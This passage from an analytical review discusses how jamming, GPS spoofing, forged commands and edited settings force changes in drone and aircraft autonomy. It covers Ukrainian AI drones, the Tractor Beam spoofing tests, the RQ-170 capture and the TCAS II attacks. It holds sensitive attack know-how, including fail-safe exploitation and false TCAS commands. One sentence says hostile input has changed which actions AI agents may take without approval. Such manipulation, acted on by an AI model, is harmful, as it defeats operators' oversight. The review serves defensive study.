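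Other experts describe the Hornet differently. Analysts told the BBC that Hornets can identify and track targets autonomously after being launched towards a designated area, according to *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026). Nick Brown of the defence-intelligence company Janes said that Ukraine could launch hundreds of them towards a rough target area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as the drones find them.

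These accounts are hard to reconcile. They could both be partly right if the software finds possible targets and asks an operator to confirm them while the Starlink connection lasts, but neither report establishes this. Zhluktenko is closer to the units that fly such drones, though he also serves in the army whose practice he describes. If Brown's description is complete, the Hornet is highly autonomous from launch, and jamming its link would change much less.

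### The June 2025 strikes

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with FPV drones that it had smuggled close to them by truck. Many accounts treat the operation, known as Spiderweb, as an early case of drones continuing on their own after losing their control link. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and then used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads activated automatically at the target.

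Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) checked parts of the story against video and satellite images. The released footage showed ArduPilot's ground-station program with a route of preset waypoints, which supports the claim that the drones could fly part of the way without a pilot. However, Janes judged that once the drones arrived, operators probably took manual control to guide them to particular aircraft.

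Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) likewise credits ArduPilot with keeping the drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. It also mentions reports that Ukraine had used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to find the planes' weak spots, but cautions that the full details were not yet known.

The evidence for autonomous navigation is fairly good. An autopilot that hobbyists have used for years can follow a stored route without a radio link or AI. The evidence that any drone picked out and struck an aircraft after losing its link is the SBU's statement, and the SBU had an obvious interest in making its drones sound hard to stop.

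The damage figures also differ. Ukraine said the operation hit 41 aircraft. Janes could confirm 12 destroyed and two damaged, with another eight possibly damaged, for a total of 22 at most. Satellite images may miss light damage, so the gap doesn't prove Ukraine's number is false. We can't tell from either number how many of the drones had lost their link.

### How much does target lock help?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including guidance in the final approach, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These are the best-known figures, and they come from interviews with people at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on the numbers. Some of those companies sell the technology. CSIS summarizes the gain as "three to four times", but an increase from 10% to 70% is sevenfold and one from 20% to 80% is fourfold.

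CSIS adds that a target now takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. These numbers shouldn't count as separate confirmation, because they follow from the success rates. At a 12% success rate, a hit takes about eight drones on average, and at 75% it takes 1.3.

Jajcay's figures are more useful for checking the claim because he counted his own team's sorties. The drone hit the intended target and exploded in 43% of them, and enemy jamming brought it down in 31%. In about another 10%, the drone hit the target but the warhead didn't explode.

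If target lock had made enemy jamming harmless, and the rescued drones had done as well as the others, the overall success rate would have matched that of the sorties that escaped jamming. Out of 100 sorties, 69 escaped enemy jamming, and 43 of those (62%) succeeded. Counting hits where the warhead failed raises that to 53 (77%). The claimed 70–80% is therefore possible for a team like Jajcay's, but only if those hits count and the lock rescues every jammed drone. It can't rescue a drone that loses its link before the pilot has seen the target. It might, however, save some drones lost to terrain or pilot error, which this calculation ignores.

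The baseline success rate is just as uncertain. Jajcay's 43% falls to 20–30% if the total includes missions his team had to decline. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. An increase to 75% would be about a sixfold improvement for a team starting at 12%, but would less than double the success rate of a team starting at 43%.

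### When the lock moves

A tracker can also lose its target or switch to another object. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. These drones' lock-on mode reportedly had other glitches around that time. One video can't show how common the problem is, and the institute doesn't attribute this failure to jamming.

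Ukrainian users have reported similar limits. The commander of a National Guard drone unit called his tests of target lock "quite inconclusive" because the target had to stand out clearly from the background, according to a Euromaidan Press summary of a Forbes article. A National Guard programmer told Euromaidan Press that a lock often depends on how many pixels the target fills, and that detection is much less reliable when the target fills only a few.

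A pilot who locks on from far away keeps the drone outside the jammer's range, but the target is then small in the picture and the lock is weaker. Waiting gives a better picture but risks losing the link before the pilot can lock on. A jammer can therefore make an attack less accurate without affecting the camera, by making pilots lock on early. If the lock moves to another object after the link has failed, nobody can correct it.

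Drones that search for their own targets can also miss ones that a sharp-eyed pilot could spot. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that this happened regularly when AI-assisted drones were tested on the battlefield, even though the developers had plenty of footage of Russian tanks for training.

### Missiles that home on the jammer

Missile designers dealt with a similar problem decades earlier. A radar-guided missile steers towards the radar echo from an aircraft. The aircraft can mask that echo with radio noise, which makes it hard for the missile to measure distance. But the noise comes from the aircraft itself, so it reveals the aircraft's direction, and a missile can steer by direction alone. Many missiles, including the American AMRAAM air-to-air missile, therefore have a *home-on-jam* mode, in which the seeker (the sensor in the missile's nose) follows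 the noise instead of the echo.

The textbook countermeasure uses two aircraft that take turns jamming. Each time they swap, the missile turns toward the new source of noise. These turns waste energy, and the missile may pass between the two aircraft. The seeker is working as designed, but the aircraft control when it changes direction. A seeker that keeps to one source for a while is harder to pull back and forth, but it also takes longer to switch away from the wrong source.

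This trick would not work on a drone that has already locked onto a target with its camera, because camera tracking doesn't use radio signals. The nearest equivalent is a visual decoy that makes the tracker switch from one object to another.

### Planned by the user or forced by the jammer?

When a drone has target lock, jamming still forces a transition, but usually one that the drone's user planned for and benefits from. The pilot marked the target knowing that the link might fail, and when it does, the drone continues the attack as the pilot intended. By jamming the link, the Russian crew under attack cuts off the only person who could have called the attack off.

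Losing the link can instead trigger a more autonomous mode, as in the SBU's account of the air-base strikes. The user still wrote the rule, but whoever jams the link decides when and where it applies, and that may be the user's own side. In Jajcay's figures, enemy jamming ended 31% of sorties and unannounced friendly jamming about 3%, so his own army caused roughly one in eleven of the losses to jamming. Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers sometimes switched them on when they heard a drone, before finding out whose it was. If drones started searching for targets when they lost their link, some would do so above friendly troops.

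The accounts from Ukraine discussed here describe no case in which jamming caused a drone to attack something its operator had not chosen, but they do contain warnings. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, from September 2026, quotes an expert who expects operators to guide drones to the target area even when the drones then search by themselves. He said that if a drone flew 200 kilometres alone, an error on the way could make it a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

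Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, told UNN that a human should make the final decision. The same article describes a system that can recognise a target and make the final approach after a prolonged loss of communication. For a human to make the final decision in that case, they have to make it before the link fails. With target lock, that decision may be 15 seconds old when the drone hits, and little about a target such as a truck can change in that time. On a long flight without a link, the decision may be hours old, and a different truck may be at those coordinates.

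## What happens when navigation signals are jammed or faked?

A drone that has lost its control link can still fly home if it knows where it is. Most drones get their position from satellite navigation systems such as the American GPS and Russia's GLONASS. An adversary can jam these signals or fake them, which is called spoofing. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that jamming adds random error to a position, while spoofing adds systematic error. Strong jamming leaves the drone with no position at all.

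Software can easily detect a missing position but has much more trouble detecting a wrong one, so a trigger that responds well to jamming may do nothing against spoofing, or may even help it succeed.

### Losing a position and getting a wrong one

A drone that can't determine its position loses the functions that depend on it. PX4 switches a piloted quadcopter to a mode that holds only its altitude, and drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI do something similar. DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight* explains that a DJI drone that loses both GPS and its camera-based positioning can no longer hover or brake on its own, and drifts with the wind. A wind of 5 metres a second would carry it 300 metres in a minute. The switch takes about 3 to 11 seconds, depending on the model, so two different models flying side by side can react to the same interference at different times.

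The pilot can at least tell when this happens, because a light on the drone blinks yellow. DJI advises landing as soon as possible.

A false position may trigger no warning. Suppose the armed patrol drone from the first section is hovering over a road, and a false signal shifts its calculated position 50 metres to the east. The drone flies 50 metres west to correct the apparent error. It is now 50 metres from the road, but its own map, and probably the pilot's, shows it back where it started. Its level of autonomy hasn't changed, because the software was authorised to hold a position and, by its own calculation, did so.

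Having no position can be a more urgent problem for a drone than having a false one. Without a position, a drone flying between buildings may drift and crash within seconds, while a small, constant position error in open country might do no harm. A false position is more dangerous when an adversary can choose it and keep changing it.

### Four consumer drones

In *Tractor Beam* (2019), Noh, Kwon and colleagues asked whether a defender could use false GPS signals to steer a hostile drone away from a protected site. They objected to ordinary countermeasures, much as Chen, Dong and Duan did, because a jammed drone that hovers or lands is still at the site, perhaps with explosives on board. They also expected a serious attacker to use an autopilot, which depends on GPS, because defenders would jam the control link.

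A GPS fault normally triggers a fail-safe, however, and a drone that has stopped using GPS is hard to steer with fake GPS signals. The researchers therefore had to find out how each drone responds when it loses the signal and when a signal returns.

The researchers chose four consumer drones: the DJI Phantom 3 Standard, the DJI Phantom 4, the Parrot Bebop 2 and the 3DR Solo. The manuals of the first three covered loss of the control link but not loss of GPS, so the researchers transmitted false signals and watched the pilot's app. They did the same with the Solo, and could also read its rules because its software is based on ArduPilot's public code.

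These tests used a crude form of spoofing, in which the false signal doesn't line up with the genuine ones. The receiver first loses the satellites, as if jammed, and starts searching again. It may then lock onto the false signal because it is stronger. In a smoother form, the false signal matches the genuine ones so closely that the receiver switches to it without interruption. Noh and colleagues describe the smooth form as more difficult and expensive.

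All four drones left their planned route when the crude signal arrived, but they recovered in different ways:

- The Phantom 3 held its altitude using air pressure alone. After a while its receiver accepted the false signal, and the drone went back to hovering with GPS.
- The Phantom 4 hovered using its optical sensors and at first stayed in that mode. Its app still showed weak signals from four satellites, which the researchers took to be GLONASS. When they interfered with GLONASS too, the drone accepted the false GPS signal and returned to a GPS hover.
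- The Bebop 2 hovered, accepted the false signal after about a minute, and resumed its planned route.
- The Solo held its altitude and raised an alarm. Its receiver also accepted the false signal in the end, but by then the drone was in a mode that ignores GPS, and it stayed there.

From this the researchers built a classification with four types of fail-safe behaviour.

| Type | After losing GPS | After a GPS signal returns | Drones found |
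|---|---|---|---|
| I | Holds its place or altitude without GPS | Hovers with GPS | Phantom 3 Standard, Phantom 4 |
| II | Hovers without GPS | Resumes its planned route | Bebop 2 |
| III | Holds its altitude without GPS | Stays in the fail-safe until the pilot acts | 3DR Solo |
| IV | Lands | Continues the fail-safe | None |

Type IV is there only for completeness, since the researchers couldn't find a drone that belonged to it.

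### Recovery onto a false signal

The two Phantoms and the Bebop left their fail-safe because a signal had returned, and nothing in their observed behaviour suggests that they first checked whether it was genuine. One false signal could therefore force two transitions, first stopping the planned flight and making the drone operate without GPS, then making it rely on GPS again. On the Phantom 4, interference with GLONASS contributed to this effect.

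The second transition is more dangerous. On the Bebop, it restored all of the drone's permissions, so the drone could again fly its route without a pilot, but now from a position that somebody else had chosen. The Phantoms recovered less autonomy and did not resume their route. However, they were allowed to correct for drift while hovering with GPS, which was enough to let the researchers move them.

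These recovery rules make sense for accidental faults. Drones often lose GPS between tall buildings, and one that ended its flight after every gap would be nearly useless in a city. Noh and colleagues argue that designers wrote the recovery procedure for such gaps without considering spoofing. Earlier researchers had pointed out that crude spoofing can be detected because the receiver loses its fix for tens of seconds. The drones reacted to that loss, but three of the four disregarded it once a signal was available.

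The risk of trusting a GPS signal that returns after an outage depends on where the drone flies. If one outage in 10,000 over a city ends with a false signal, a drone that accepts the returning signal will rarely be wrong. Near a front line, perhaps one outage in three ends with a false signal. A drone following the same rule would then resume GPS navigation with a false position after a third of outages, even though nobody has tampered with its software.

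The Solo's rule avoids this but needs an attentive pilot. If an adversary has also jammed the control link, the pilot can't choose a new mode, and the drone holds its altitude but not its position. A pilot who still has a link could also undo the protection by selecting a mode that uses GPS, which would let the false signal take effect. The pilot may be tempted to do this when the app shows a good satellite fix again. The rules for restoring permission need to specify how long a drone should treat a returning signal as unreliable.

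### How well the steering worked

Once the drones relied on the false position, the researchers could steer them. When the researchers simulated a drift in one direction, the Phantoms flew in the other. The Bebop always flies from its calculated position towards its next waypoint, so changing the calculated position changed its heading.

Steering the Solo required a different approach, because a crude signal would trigger a fail-safe that the drone doesn't leave by itself. The Solo compares the speed reported by GPS with the speed its motion sensors predict, and starts the fail-safe only after repeated disagreement. In a simulation, Noh and colleagues used the smooth form of spoofing to steer the drone while keeping the disagreement below the level that triggers the fail-safe. Because the fail-safe never started, the Solo's cautious rule for leaving it offered no protection. The fail-safe's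 reaction to a crude signal was observed on a real Solo, but the steering was shown only in simulation.

Noh and colleagues measured the angle between the direction they wanted and the direction the drone took. It stayed under 20 degrees for the Phantom 3, 3 degrees for the Phantom 4, 10 degrees for the Bebop 2 and 9 degrees for the simulated Solo. Eight of the Phantom 3's ten runs stayed within 10 degrees. They thought the Phantom 4 did better because its extra sensors made it more stable. After a kilometre, an error of 20 degrees would put a drone about 340 metres to one side, and an error of 3 degrees about 50 metres. That is accurate enough to push a drone away from an airport, and a defender who could see it drifting could adjust the signal on the way.

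The paper claims that its strategies can force the drones to move in any direction, but the evidence is limited. Each of the three real drones made ten runs, and the reported runs always aimed the Phantom 3 west, the Phantom 4 east and the Bebop north. The Phantoms' response to drift should work the same way in every direction, so it is reasonable to extrapolate, though the flights did not test this. For the Solo, the researchers simulated 15 false starting positions.

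Route-following rules also limit how an attacker can steer a drone. When the researchers gave the simulated drone two other common sets of rules, it would move in only three directions, no matter what false position it received. They could still have steered it to other places by making it zigzag.

A defender would also need a lot of preparation. Noh and colleagues assume a detection system that locates the drone and identifies its model, a jammer for the control link, and an earlier study of how that model's fail-safe and route-following work. In the Bebop tests they already knew the destination, which a defender would have to estimate. Steering a drone therefore demands much more than forcing it to hover. Choosing exactly where a drone goes also takes more skill than making it resume its flight with a wrong position, so the steering result is less worrying than the recovery result.

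### What earlier work left out

In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) examined what a spoofer needs to take over a drone and how far the spoofer can then control it. They defined capture as the point when the spoofer gains the ability to eventually specify the drone's estimates of its position and velocity. The drone might then fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. They considered both covert spoofing, where the spoofer tries to avoid detection, and overt spoofing, where the spoofer does not.

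Noh and colleagues mainly criticize the 2014 model for having no GPS fail-safe. The simulated drone keeps using GPS throughout, whereas a real drone may detect the interference, change mode and stop responding to the false signals. They add that the simulated drone's direction of travel kept changing in ways the spoofer couldn't predict, which would be dangerous near buildings or aircraft.

The criticism is fair, but how much it matters depends on the type of spoofing. A smooth enough takeover never triggers a fail-safe that waits for a lost signal, so leaving that fail-safe out makes the model only slightly less accurate. The omission matters a lot for crude spoofing, and for drones like the Solo that compare GPS with other sensors. The 2014 paper did consider how a spoofer might pass such a comparison by keeping the false path close to the planned one, but Noh and colleagues object that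 this restricts where the drone can go.

Three of the 2014 researchers had already tested spoofing on a real aircraft. In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys report that a signal from half a mile away made a drone's receiver calculate that the drone was rising straight up, so the drone descended to compensate. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone in this way. That claim comes from the researchers' own university, but the descent is hard to explain without spoofing.

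Other experiments used a false position to trigger an automatic response. Noh and colleagues describe a 2015 demonstration by Huang and Yang, in which a DJI drone landed because its calculated position lay inside a no-fly zone. The geofence worked as designed, but the drone was actually outside the zone.

Many demonstrations from this period used easy conditions. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (Kumar, Kasbekar and Maity, 2022) lists seven successful attacks on civilian drones. In six, the drone was hovering or standing still, and the seventh took place under laboratory conditions. At least four were indoors or in a laboratory, where real satellite signals were weak or absent. Such tests show that a receiver will accept a false signal, but they can't show how a drone changes mode when it loses the real ones in flight.

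### Are newer drones harder to deceive?

Kumar and colleagues tried the crude form of spoofing on a newer DJI drone, the Mavic 2 Pro. Outdoors, after the drone had found the genuine satellites, it rejected the false signals and kept its true location. They concluded that DJI had fixed the weakness in its firmware (the software built into the drone), but they had no access to the firmware and were guessing from the drone's behaviour. They tested one drone with one simple attack and describe no flight, so the result is weak evidence of how its fail-safe would behave in the air.

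The phone used as the drone's controller did accept the false signal and showed the wrong place. This matters if any of the drone's instructions depend on the phone's position. Noh and colleagues describe a 2016 demonstration in which Luo set another DJI drone, the Phantom 3 Advanced, to follow the pilot's phone. When Luo changed the phone's calculated position, the drone moved. A drone receiver that rejects false signals can't prevent this, because the drone's own position is correct. Noh and colleagues considered the method impractical for a defender, who would have to reach the phone without affecting the drone.

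More careful attacks worked better. Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022), in *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, tested popular drones from DJI and another manufacturer, Autel, in a controlled chamber. They found that the drones were still vulnerable, but that taking complete control required carefully adjusting the false signals in real time. This is consistent with the results of Kumar and colleagues, who used recorded scenarios that did not respond to the target. Together, the two studies suggest that the attack has become harder since the Phantom 3, at least against DJI's drones. They don't show how many newer models still exit fail-safe mode when they receive a false signal. Finding that out would require repeating the KAIST tests on those models.

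Research on attacks has also advanced, especially on spoofing that never sets off a trigger. Zeng and colleagues describe work by Gao and others that shifted a drone's heading by 1.13 degrees within 670 seconds without raising an alarm. A drone that flew another ten kilometres with that error would end up about 200 metres off course. In a study by He and others, false positions that adapted to two drones' movements made them collide. Zeng and colleagues also describe attacks timed for moments when the target depends most on satellite navigation, such as after leaving a tunnel. In that work, the success rate rose from below 40% to about 75%.

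One response is to reduce a drone's autonomy when it detects signs that its position may be wrong. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) recommends future research on this. Such a policy would give an adversary another way to force a change in autonomy, and it would do little against the slow shifts that Gao and others achieved, since the drone has to detect a problem first. Authenticated signals and comparisons with other sensors could make that detection more reliable.

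### Iran and the RQ-170

The best-known claim of a military drone being taken with false navigation signals concerns the RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance aircraft that Iran captured in December 2011. US officials acknowledged losing a drone, Iran showed a largely intact RQ-170 on television, and President Obama asked for it back. Iran said its cyberwarfare unit had taken control of the aircraft and landed it.

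An Iranian engineer gave the Christian Science Monitor a more detailed account. Iran first jammed the control signals the drone received from satellites and the ground, and the drone fell back on a GPS-guided autopilot. Iran then supplied false GPS signals, and the drone landed in Iran at what it had calculated to be its home base in Afghanistan.

If this is true, the jamming first forced the drone to operate more autonomously, and the false position then determined where it went. If the link had still been working when the false position was sent, a crew could have noticed that the camera view didn't match the map, or sent the drone somewhere else. Without the link, the drone's ordinary return-home routine would have taken it to the enemy.

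American aeronautical engineers disputed this claim, saying that the RQ-170 doesn't use GPS as its main navigation sensor. It relies on inertial navigation, which calculates a position from the aircraft's own movements and receives no outside signal that an enemy could fake. The objection is serious but perhaps not decisive, because inertial positions become less accurate over time, and Zeng and colleagues note that drones commonly use satellite navigation to correct them. Whether the RQ-170 did so, and how large a correction it would have accepted, isn't publicly established.

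The American military's GPS signals are also encrypted, so Iran couldn't simply have imitated them. Shepard and colleagues call the engineer's claims highly questionable, but they conjecture that jamming the military signals might have made the secret drone fall back on civilian ones, which anyone can imitate. That would itself be a forced transition, from a protected source of position to an unprotected one.

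The wreck is inconclusive evidence. Dan Goure, an analyst at the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, thought its good condition ruled out engine or navigation failure and left either an attack or a fault in the command system. But some US officials said the drone had broken into three pieces and Iran had reassembled it for display. If they were right, the aircraft could simply have come down after its operators lost control. Both countries had an interest in their version, since Iran wanted to look capable and the United States wanted its drones to look secure.

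In 2013 Iran released video that it said came from the drone's memory, including a landing at Kandahar in Afghanistan. If the footage is genuine, Iran was able to read some of the stored data, but an ordinary landing at Kandahar isn't evidence of how the drone came down in Iran.

A flight record from the last hours could do that if it showed that jamming cut the link, that the drone then started to return by itself, and that its calculated position moved away from its real one. None of this has been publicly established. The 2012 test by Shepard and colleagues showed that false signals can move a real aircraft, which made the second half of the story more credible, but the test used a civilian drone. The University of Texas at Austin also wrote that the loss of the RQ-170 had not proven the danger.

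### Strike drones sent off course

Militaries use spoofing against drones in war. Zeng and colleagues report that GPS spoofing over large areas during the war between Russia and Ukraine gave Russian drones incorrect positions. They don't name a type of drone, a date or a particular flight, or say whether the drones changed mode.

A strike drone can go off course without changing mode. If it is following a stored route and switches smoothly to a false position, it keeps navigating as before but arrives somewhere else. Its level of autonomy was already high and does not change. A crude signal could produce the same result in two steps, as it did with the Bebop. The drone first loses its position and continues by some other method, then returns to satellite navigation when the false signal becomes available. A better recovery rule might have saved the mission in this second case, but would have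 made no difference in the first.

Investigators can't tell these cases apart from the crash site alone. To show that a forced transition occurred, they would need the drone's record of its modes, or at least a drone of the same type to test. An army that recovers an enemy drone may have both, but it has little reason to publish what it finds, because the enemy would then know which rule to change.

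The same interference affects aircraft that nobody is trying to attack. Zeng and colleagues cite reports of more than 1,600 cases of satellite navigation interference affecting civil aviation in the Baltic region in the first half of 2024, which they link to battlefield electronic warfare. A civilian drone inspecting power lines in such an area could lose its position and start a fail-safe because of a jammer aimed at another target. If it then received a fake signal also meant for another target, a drone with the Bebop's recovery rule would resume its route from the wrong place.

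## Can a false message or an altered setting change the mode directly?

Jamming and spoofing change a drone's mode by triggering its own rules. An intruder can instead send the drone a false command or edit one of those rules. A drone that accepts a false order to land will land, even if its link is strong and its position reading is correct.

The drone's records may then show healthy sensors and a valid command. But this attack requires more than jamming does, because the attacker needs either a message that the drone will accept or access to the drone, its ground station or its software.

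### Commands that nobody checks

Unprotected MAVLink messages can let an attacker stop a drone's mission partway through, and they are one case of a wider problem. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain in *Vulnerabilities Analysis and Secure Controlling for Unmanned Aerial System* that some flight-control programs don't check whether a command is valid, so an attacker who injects commands can take over the drone.

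In one experiment, Michael Hooper and others sent a malformed message to a Parrot Bebop 2 drone. The drone's developers had apparently not written a check for that kind of error. The navigation program stopped and the drone fell to the ground. It didn't hover or make a controlled landing, presumably because the program that would have started a fail-safe was no longer running. The experiment involved one consumer drone with one programming error, so we can infer little about other models from it.

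Messages to human crews can have the same weakness. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers the applications that controllers and pilots use to exchange text messages. Because these have limited authentication and encryption, an attacker could send a crew a fraudulent cancellation of its clearance. A clearance is a controller's permission to fly a certain route or altitude, so the false message would change what the crew may do. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, had announced an advisory on flaws in one such data link a month earlier. GAO's example is hypothetical, and a crew that doubts a message can call the controller by voice, which a drone can't do.

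### Orders from the real ground station

An intruder who controls the ground station can command the drone without forging messages. Rout and Kumar list what an operator can do from there, including setting the route, speed and altitude, ordering a take-off or landing, and operating the payload. The intruder can do all of this too. Authenticating the messages would not help, because they come from the right station over the right link.

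The usual example is a virus that infected a ground control station at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada in 2011, according to Yang and colleagues. They call it "keylogger", which is also the general term for software that records what people type. The infection shows that malicious software can reach a military ground station. It is much weaker evidence that an intruder could change a drone's mode from there, because recording keystrokes doesn't control the drone.

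### Editing the rule

Many commercial drones have built-in files that set their no-fly zones and maximum height. Yang and colleagues write that drones usually store these files without encryption, and that someone with access can edit them to remove the restrictions. They report this in a review of known threats and don't measure how many current models it applies to.

The person editing the file may well be the drone's owner. Rout and Kumar note that manufacturers load many flight restrictions before they sell a drone, while authorities announce others at short notice, for instance when a large crowd gathers. There are few ways to enforce these temporary restrictions if the user ignores them or an attacker has compromised the drone's software. A geofence in an editable file therefore protects much better against mistakes than against deliberate crossings.

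Raising a fail-safe's threshold can almost disable it under heavy jamming, even though its settings page still shows it as switched on. The drone from the first section reacts after five missed messages in a row. If someone changes the five to 50 and the link goes completely silent, the drone reacts after 50 seconds instead of five, which may still be tolerable. But if jamming destroys 80% of the messages, the average wait rises from about ten seconds to about four days, far longer than the battery would last.

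An attacker can edit mission files in the same way. Shrestha and colleagues warned that operators often keep flight paths in databases an intruder could reach. Altering the waypoints doesn't change the drone's level of autonomy, because the drone is still following a route, as it was permitted to do. But if the file also specifies where the drone should change mode, such as where to begin searching, an intruder who edits that point changes where the transition happens.

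Yang and colleagues propose generating a drone's controller automatically from a list of security rules, with a method that treats the environment as an opponent. One rule forbids unauthorised changes to the drone's built-in software during flight. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover the time on the ground, when files are easiest to edit. The researchers tested their method only in simulation.

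Software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks for a user, also have permission settings, and hostile input has changed which actions an agent may take without approval.

### Tampered updates

A tampered update could make any of these changes on every machine that installs it. There is less evidence for this route than for the others. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report by the organisers of a series of expert workshops, concludes that autonomous systems depend on open-source software and on a deep supply chain that nobody can control, and inherit the weaknesses of both. This is a reason to take the route seriously, but it is a general expert judgement, not an experimental result, and it doesn't show how often an attacker could get a false update past a manufacturer's checks.

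Refusing updates isn't a good answer either. It protects against tampered updates but leaves the system exposed to the other known flaws, which manufacturers fix through updates.

### How TCAS II hands out instructions

The best evidence that a false message can change a mode directly comes from passenger aircraft. Almost every commercial airliner carries the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), a last defence against mid-air collisions that works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, reads their altitude from the replies, and calculates their distance from how long the replies take.

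TCAS II gives two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* warns the crew that another aircraft may become a threat. A *resolution advisory* tells them how to avoid it, for example by climbing or descending. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller has told them to do something else. Some modern airliners can fly the manoeuvre automatically.

The system reacts earlier or later depending on its *sensitivity level*, which it normally sets by altitude. At a low enough level it still warns about traffic but no longer gives instructions. Pilots can select this restricted mode, and a ground station can order it by radio. The designers added the ground command for places such as parallel runways, where aircraft legitimately fly close together and the system would otherwise give many unnecessary instructions. If several ground stations send different levels, the aircraft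 adopts the lowest.

That last rule makes sense when every ground station is honest, but if one is malicious, the attacker's setting takes effect whenever it is the lowest.

### The laboratory attacks

Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, attacked a certified TCAS II installation inside a shielded enclosure while a simulator supplied flight data. In one attack, they impersonated a ground station and ordered a lower sensitivity level. The aircraft equipment cannot check who sent such an order. Every change took effect as soon as the unit received the message, and the cockpit display switched to warnings-only mode.

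The change expires after a few minutes unless the attacker repeats the command, and an alert crew could notice the new mode on the display. It can cause harm only if two aircraft are on a collision course during that time, and even then the controllers may intervene or the pilots may see the other aircraft and avoid it. An attacker who wanted a collision would have to cause such an encounter or wait for one. The more likely damage is that many aircraft fly for a while without a protection their crews count on.

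The researchers also created false aircraft, which was much harder. TCAS II measures distance by timing replies, so a reply that comes too late makes the false aircraft appear too far away to matter. In another researcher's earlier attempt, the delay made the false aircraft appear about 900 kilometres away. Longo and colleagues sent replies fast enough to make a false aircraft appear next to the real one. In 200 trials with a false aircraft at very close range, the traffic warning took up to 10 seconds to appear and the instruction up to 20. In some situations they could also choose which instruction the crew received.

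They calculate that an attacker could do this from up to 4.2 kilometres away. An airliner at cruising speed covers that distance in about 16 seconds, which by their estimate gives the attacker about an 80% chance of success. I would treat this number with caution, because an airliner at cruising speed is usually around ten kilometres up, out of range of a transmitter on the ground. The aircraft at risk are those near an airport, which fly lower and slower.

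The test conditions also favoured the attacker. No other aircraft shared the radio channel, whereas a real attacker would have to pick out one aircraft's signals among many. They would also need a strong enough transmitter and, to trigger an instruction, would have to know the aircraft's position and movement precisely. The experiments used equipment from only one manufacturer, Garmin, but this matters less than usual because the weaknesses are in the common standard.

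The manufacturers who replied to the researchers accepted the findings but saw no need to act, since every system that follows the standard has the same problem. Airbus already knew about the false ground command. The manufacturers are right that the standard is at fault, but this leaves each of them with little reason to act before the others.

### CISA's judgement

CISA published both flaws in January 2025. Its *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (2025) states that an attacker could exploit them in a laboratory, but that doing so required very specific conditions and was unlikely elsewhere. CISA had received no reports of public exploitation at that time.

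Airlines can fully protect against the false ground command by installing a transponder (the radio that answers queries from other aircraft and from the ground) that meets a newer standard, or by replacing TCAS II with its successor, ACAS X. ACAS X's draft rules don't use the sensitivity level in their calculations, so a false command to change it would have no effect on them. Longo and colleagues describe this as an inadvertent repair. In 2024 they expected ACAS X to enter service only in the 2030s, which would make the transponder the more practical option for now.

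CISA had no mitigation for false aircraft, and ACAS X may not provide one. Longo and colleagues cite work by Smith and others in which attacks on ACAS X, simulated only in software, succeeded between 44% and 79% of the time and moved aircraft an average of 590 feet off their path.

I find the word "unlikely" more convincing for the false aircraft than for the false ground command. CISA describes both flaws as having high attack complexity, but it scores the complexity of the false command as low. It also rates that flaw as more severe, at 7.1 out of 10 compared with 6.0 for the false aircraft. The researchers also think the false command is simple enough for an attacker with limited expertise to send. "Unlikely" could still be right if few people have a reason to send it.

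### A forced transition without AI

TCAS II contains no AI in the usual sense, since it compares distance, altitude and closing speed with fixed thresholds. But it does have a permission state, which can allow it to display traffic, warn the crew, instruct them and, on some aircraft, have the autopilot carry out the instruction. The false ground command forces a transition to a lower level of autonomy by removing the permission to instruct, even though every sensor works and nobody on board chose the change.

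False aircraft are a less clear-cut case, since the system had permission to give instructions all along. They change who controls the aircraft's climb or descent. The crew follows the controller until a resolution advisory begins, when the machine's instruction takes priority. On an airliner that flies the manoeuvre automatically, no pilot has to act. This resembles the warship in the first section, where work passes to the machine when a track comes too close. I would count it as a forced transition upwards, though someone who reserves the term for changed permissions could reasonably disagree.

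More intelligent software would not remove either problem. The false command changes what the system may do, so it works equally well however well the system uses its permissions. Better judgement might help against a false aircraft if the software could independently check whether the aircraft was there.

### False alerts over Washington

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after CISA's advisory, crews approaching Washington National Airport received warnings about other aircraft nearby. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from radio recordings and the data that aircraft broadcast. The alerts continued for about three hours and affected ten aircraft. Eight crews reported resolution advisories, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The weather was clear enough for visual approaches, but the pilots saw no other aircraft and the controllers'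 radar showed none.

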